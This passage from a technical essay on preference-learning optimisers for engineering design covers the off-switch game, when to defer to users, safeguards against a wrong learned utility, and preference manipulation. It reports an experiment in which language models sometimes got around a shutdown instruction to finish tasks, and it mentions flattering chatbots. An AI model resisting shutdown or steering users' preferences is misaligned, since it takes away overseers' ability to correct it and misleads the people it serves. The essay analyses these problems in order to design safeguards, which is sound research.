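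Carroll and colleagues agree that some influence is welcome, since teaching and therapy are meant to change people. They also observe that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts. If a program shows an engineer that 20 g of extra mass would halve the deflection, it changes what the engineer asks for, but few engineers would object.

Influence can also be deliberate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to express preferences that fit the model the system assumes. Showing an engineer the weighted cost beside each bracket might do this. The engineer's answers would probably become more consistent, but the engineer might also stop mentioning faults that the formula omits.

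### Demonstrated and possible effects

The experiments on anchoring and question format show that a procedure can change the preferences people state. Kanwal and Tran cite a much larger experiment, with 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. Because researchers chose the alteration, the experiment doesn't show that an optimiser would find such a strategy by itself.

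Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples in which the rewards and the way they change are known. These examples prove that an objective can reward a system for influencing its users, but they don't show how often such influence is worthwhile in real systems. The researchers do cite clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users as documented behaviour that fits their analysis.

An ordinary preferential Bayesian optimiser has little incentive to change the engineer's taste. It assumes a fixed utility, and a rule such as EUBO looks only one question ahead, so the program never calculates that a dull question now will make the engineer easier to please later. It could still shift the engineer's taste as a side effect. The incentive would appear if a company trained the rule for choosing questions on the satisfaction of real users over whole sessions. The neural acquisition function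 for virtual keyboards learned from typing performance, so there were no tastes for it to shift.

None of the design studies described so far tested whether the optimiser had changed what its users liked. The robot study checked for shifting priorities but had no comparison group, so it couldn't have shown whether the designs on the screen caused a shift. A direct test could randomly assign 40 engineers, 20 to each group, to sessions that open with either light or stiff brackets. At the end, everyone would choose between the same two new brackets, one light and one stiff. If 14 of the 20 who started with light brackets chose the light one, and only 6 of the other 20 did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Repeating the comparison a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

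## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong utility

An engineer can limit the harm from a learned utility without knowing exactly where it is wrong. Some safeguards restrict which designs the optimiser may choose, and others require a test or the user's approval before a design goes into use.

### Limits the utility can't trade away

A utility function allows trade-offs, so a bracket can make up for low strength by looking good. If the engineer sets the strength limit as a separate constraint, good looks can't compensate for breaking it. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) writes this kind of problem as

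maximise f(x) subject to c(x) ≥ λ.

The system learns a utility f, such as a design's visual appeal, from the user's comparisons. It then searches for the design with the highest f among those that satisfy c ≥ λ, where c measures performance and λ is the lowest acceptable value. If c measures a bracket's strength correctly, a mistake in f can make the bracket ugly but not too weak.

A program can also apply the limits before the user sees any designs. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, did this for car wheels with nine design variables. They started with 2,450,000 combinations and removed those that failed a structural simulation or a geometric check, such as whether both ends of a spoke lie inside the hub or rim. This left 30,502, about 1.2%. They then trained a neural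 network on these wheels to compress the nine variables into five. In a study with 40 people, searching the five-variable space led to closer matches with a target shape and more feasible suggestions than searching the original nine.

The structural simulation was a weak test. It applied even pressure to the rim, and a wheel passed if the program could calculate its displacement and stress with every number of spokes from five to ten. The test set no upper limit on stress, so a very weak wheel could pass. Owaki and colleagues also left out cornering, impacts, fatigue, heat, manufacturing tolerances and regulatory safety margins, so the test couldn't reject a wheel for problems with any of these. They say that their model is not meant to certify real parts.

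Errors in c matter too, because the optimiser tends to find designs whose stress the simulation underestimates. Suppose the limit is 200 MPa and the simulation's error has a standard deviation of 10 MPa. A bracket with a true stress of 205 MPa will pass 31% of the time. Lowering the limit on simulated stress to 180 MPa cuts that to less than 1%, but a good bracket with a true stress of 185 MPa then passes 31% of the time instead of 93%.

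In *constrained* search, only the final design has to meet the constraints. *Safe* search also keeps every trial within them with high probability, which matters when the trials run on a real machine. Menn and colleagues note that safe search requires assumptions about how regular the constraints are. The crash reports described earlier don't require those assumptions, but they give no guarantee.

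Safe search can also miss the best design. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with settings such as antenna tilt, points out that a safe search can find only the best point reachable from the initial safe region. For example, plates 3 to 5 mm and 7 to 9 mm thick might be acceptable, while those in between resonate with a motor. A safe search that starts at 4 mm won't reach 8 mm, even if the user would prefer that plate.

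### Choosing by a cautious estimate

A cautious rule subtracts one standard deviation from each design's estimated utility and picks the design with the highest result. Suppose the model estimates bracket A's utility at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and C's at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The results are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for C, so the rule picks A. This guards against random errors in the estimates, which are largest for designs unlike those the user has judged.

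Caution lowers the average result. If the estimates are correct and independent, C is better than A 63% of the time, and its utility is 0.2 higher on average. Choosing A anyway makes sense if a bad bracket would do a lot of harm, since C has a 12% chance of a utility below 0.5 and A has almost none. The engineer also has to decide how many standard deviations to subtract. Subtracting more than 0.4 selects A, and subtracting less selects C.

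The rule is best used only for the final choice. If the system also used it to choose questions, the user might never see C and would have no chance to show that it was good. Comparisons also do not fix the zero point of the utilities, so the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference in utility between a design and a familiar one, such as the bracket now in production.

Subtracting a standard deviation doesn't protect against a fault that the model omits. If the model has no measure of fatigue life, A's standard deviation of 0.1 doesn't include the risk that A will crack early.

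### Staying near designs the user has judged

A learned utility is least reliable for designs far from those the user has judged, so the engineer can choose to accept only designs close to them. With the kernel used earlier, requiring a correlation of at least 0.9 with a judged bracket allows thickness to differ by up to 0.32 mm.

The box that TuRPBO keeps around the current favourite has a similar effect, although Menn and colleagues designed it for efficiency. With either method, the search may miss a much better design elsewhere, and nearby designs don't always have similar outcomes. A rib that is 0.3 mm taller may hit a neighbouring part. Faults that the user can't see may also build up over many small steps. If each of 20 steps reduces fatigue life by 5%, only 36% is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding omitted attributes at their starting values, which would prevent this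 loss if the program could calculate fatigue life.

### Checks the optimiser has never used

The final design needs to be checked with new comparisons, not used in choosing it, because these can reveal errors in the learned preferences. The user could compare the final bracket with the one in production, without knowing which is which. Doing this on another day, or with a colleague who was not in the session, also guards against preferences that the session itself created.

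Engineering tests can reveal faults that nobody can see. For wheels, it would be reasonable to start with the loads that Owaki and colleagues left out. The engineer has to test only one design instead of hundreds, so they can use tests that would be too slow or expensive during the search, such as loading a prototype repeatedly until it cracks.

A check becomes less useful once it is part of the search. Suppose a test misses a fault 10% of the time, and an engineer keeps submitting faulty brackets until one passes. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 faulty brackets will pass. An engineer who sends a failed bracket back to the optimiser should therefore keep a different test in reserve for the next bracket.

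### When to ask before acting

Some programs can apply changes themselves, such as tuning a controller overnight, so they need a rule for when to ask the user first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar decision. A robot can carry out an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain whether the action would raise or lower it.

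If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real users make mistakes. Suppose a change to a bracket is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Making the change yields 0.4 on average, and leaving the bracket alone yields 0. If the program asks a user who answers wrongly with probability e, the average is

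0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × e = 0.7 − e.

Asking is therefore better than acting only if e is below 0.3. If each question subtracts c from the average, the average falls to 0.7 − e − c, so e + c must be below 0.3. A user who errs 10% of the time is then worth asking if c is below 0.2. If the change were good with probability 0.95, e + c would have to be below 0.05, and the program would do better not to ask this user even if c were zero.

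A user who can't see the relevant fault can only guess, so e is 0.5 and asking yields 0.2. A fatigue analysis that is wrong 5% of the time and costs 0.1 would yield 0.55. For such faults, the program should run the analysis instead of asking the user.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, the person misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 about 27% of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. This assumption is plausible for a bracket that is obviously too thin, but not for a hidden crack.

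*The Off-Switch Game* concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In its calculations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this trade-off as a fine balance.

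Complete obedience also has a drawback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But they find that the robot can perform worse when it has the wrong model of what the person cares about. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

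### Three rules for proposing a design

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines this game with preferential Bayesian optimisation. The user compares some designs, and the system fits a Gaussian process to the answers. The system then picks a new design and can adopt it, keep the current one or let the user choose.

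If the user makes errors and the system treats its estimate as certain, letting the user choose is never the best option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) already contained this result. Suppose the new bracket has an estimated lead of 0.2 and the user's noise is √2 σ = 1, as in earlier examples. Adopting the bracket yields 0.2. Letting the user choose yields 0.12 if the lead has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.39 if the standard deviation is 1. The two options are equally good at a standard deviation of about 0.5.

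Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. A system that used only the most probable utility never let the user choose. Systems that used the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation or sampling sometimes did, and the differences between these three were fairly small.

The paper describes three rules for picking the new design:

- The *natural* rule maximises the expected utility of the better of the two designs. This is EUBO with the current design fixed.
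- The *corporate* rule maximises the chance that the user will choose the new design.
- The *collaborative* rule maximises the expected utility of the design that the user will actually choose, allowing for errors.

In the earlier example of picking a challenger, the favourite A had an estimated utility of 1.0. The three rules score its challengers as follows.

| Rule | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
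| Natural | 1.02 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Corporate | 42% | 39% | 17% |
| Collaborative | 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.21 |

The natural and collaborative rules pick C. The corporate rule picks B, which is so similar to A that the user can hardly tell them apart. The rule is called corporate because it leads to many exchanges, which would benefit a company that charges for each use. In this example, asking about B makes the immediate choice worse, since letting the user choose between A and B yields 0.93, while keeping A yields 1.0.

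The natural and collaborative rules can choose different designs when an improvement is real but hard to notice. Suppose the system is almost certain that another bracket, F, is 0.4 better than A. The natural rule gives F a score of 1.40 and picks it over C. The collaborative rule gives it 1.27, because the user would wrongly keep A about a third of the time, so it still picks C.

Benavoli and colleagues call the natural and corporate rules the best, which doesn't fit their results. If the system knows the utility exactly and the user makes no errors, the natural and collaborative rules propose the best design, but the corporate rule may propose any design that beats the current one. If the user makes errors, all three rules propose the best design.

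They also prove that when questions are penalised, a system that is certain of the user's utility never lets the user choose, even if the user makes no errors. They advise users who value their supervisory role to leave out this penalty. But engineers still get tired of answering questions without the penalty. A firm could instead have a fixed rule that certain changes require approval, whatever the learned utility is.

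### Preferences without an exchange rate

An engineer may care about both mass and deflection without a fixed trade-off between them. If the program requires a choice, the engineer may use a slightly different weight each time. Suppose the weight on mass averages 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer will choose A over C whenever the weight exceeds 0.71, which is about 26% of the time. They will always choose C over a bracket with a mass of 1.25 kg and a deflection of 1.55 mm, because C is lighter and deflects less.

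Benavoli and colleagues show that forced choices make such a user look error-prone, even though every answer reflects a real trade-off. A system that is certain of its estimate would never let this user decide. They propose accepting "I can't choose between these" as an answer and learning a separate utility for each criterion. One design counts as better than another only if it is better on every criterion. Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are called *incomplete*.

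When preferences are incomplete and the user makes no errors, no other option is better than letting the user choose. This result is weaker than the one for a single utility, because the other options may be incomparable to letting the user choose instead of worse. Consulting the user is therefore permissible but not required.

Learning several utilities also takes more data. The paper's example uses 100 choices to learn two utilities over one design variable, which is more choices than most engineers would make. The system must have a way to proceed when neither design is better on every criterion.

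### Values that always come first

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some instructions must take priority over other benefits, however large. They cite an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to complete a task. An ordinary utility can reward this. Suppose obeying a stop command adds 10 to a program's utility, and each finished bracket adds 3. Stopping scores higher with three brackets left, but with four left, finishing them adds 12, so the program scores higher by ignoring the command.

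A larger bonus only raises the number of brackets at which this happens. An infinite bonus would make the program useless, because good and bad brackets would score the same as long as it obeyed the command. The bonus must also depend on what the user said. If running always scored higher than stopping, the program could raise its score by preventing a shutdown, and if stopping always scored higher, it could do so by causing one.

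Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks outcomes by obedience first, and by the brackets only when obedience is tied. This resembles the preferences of the user in the first section, who considered bending only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no gain in the less important value can make up for a loss in the more important one.

An engineer could put strength first in the same way, but strict priority works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a literal rule against killing might forbid driving, because every trip carries some risk. Similarly, if a lower chance of failure always came first, the optimiser would keep adding material to a bracket for smaller and smaller gains. A yes-or-no condition, such as surviving a million test cycles, avoids this problem and works much like a constraint. A stop command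 is already a yes-or-no condition, although the paper leaves the practical implementation to future work.

### When a wrong model becomes certain

The results about letting the user choose assume that the user and the system agree on the facts. An engineer who knows that a batch of alloy is poor may reject a bracket made from it, and the system might wrongly conclude that the engineer dislikes its shape. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they credit to Garber and others, and leave it to future work. They also prove that a single user has no reason to lie to the system, but accept that deception may arise with several people, as it can when a design team votes.

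Another problem is that a model's uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate, even when the model is wrong. In the earlier plate example, the system fitted a straight line to ratings of only the 2 mm and 10 mm plates, so it underrated the 4 mm plate. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the typical predictions for that plate are as follows.

| Ratings collected | Predicted rating | Stated standard deviation | True rating |
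|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.08 | 8 |

More ratings reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting its error. A cautious estimate would then subtract almost nothing for uncertainty, and a program that asks the user only when uncertainty is high would stop asking about this plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. A Gaussian process could correct this error if the user also rated plates in between, but it can't account for an attribute that is missing from the data. Fixed approval rules and tests outside the search don't depend on the model's uncertainty estimate, so they can still catch an error when that estimate is low.
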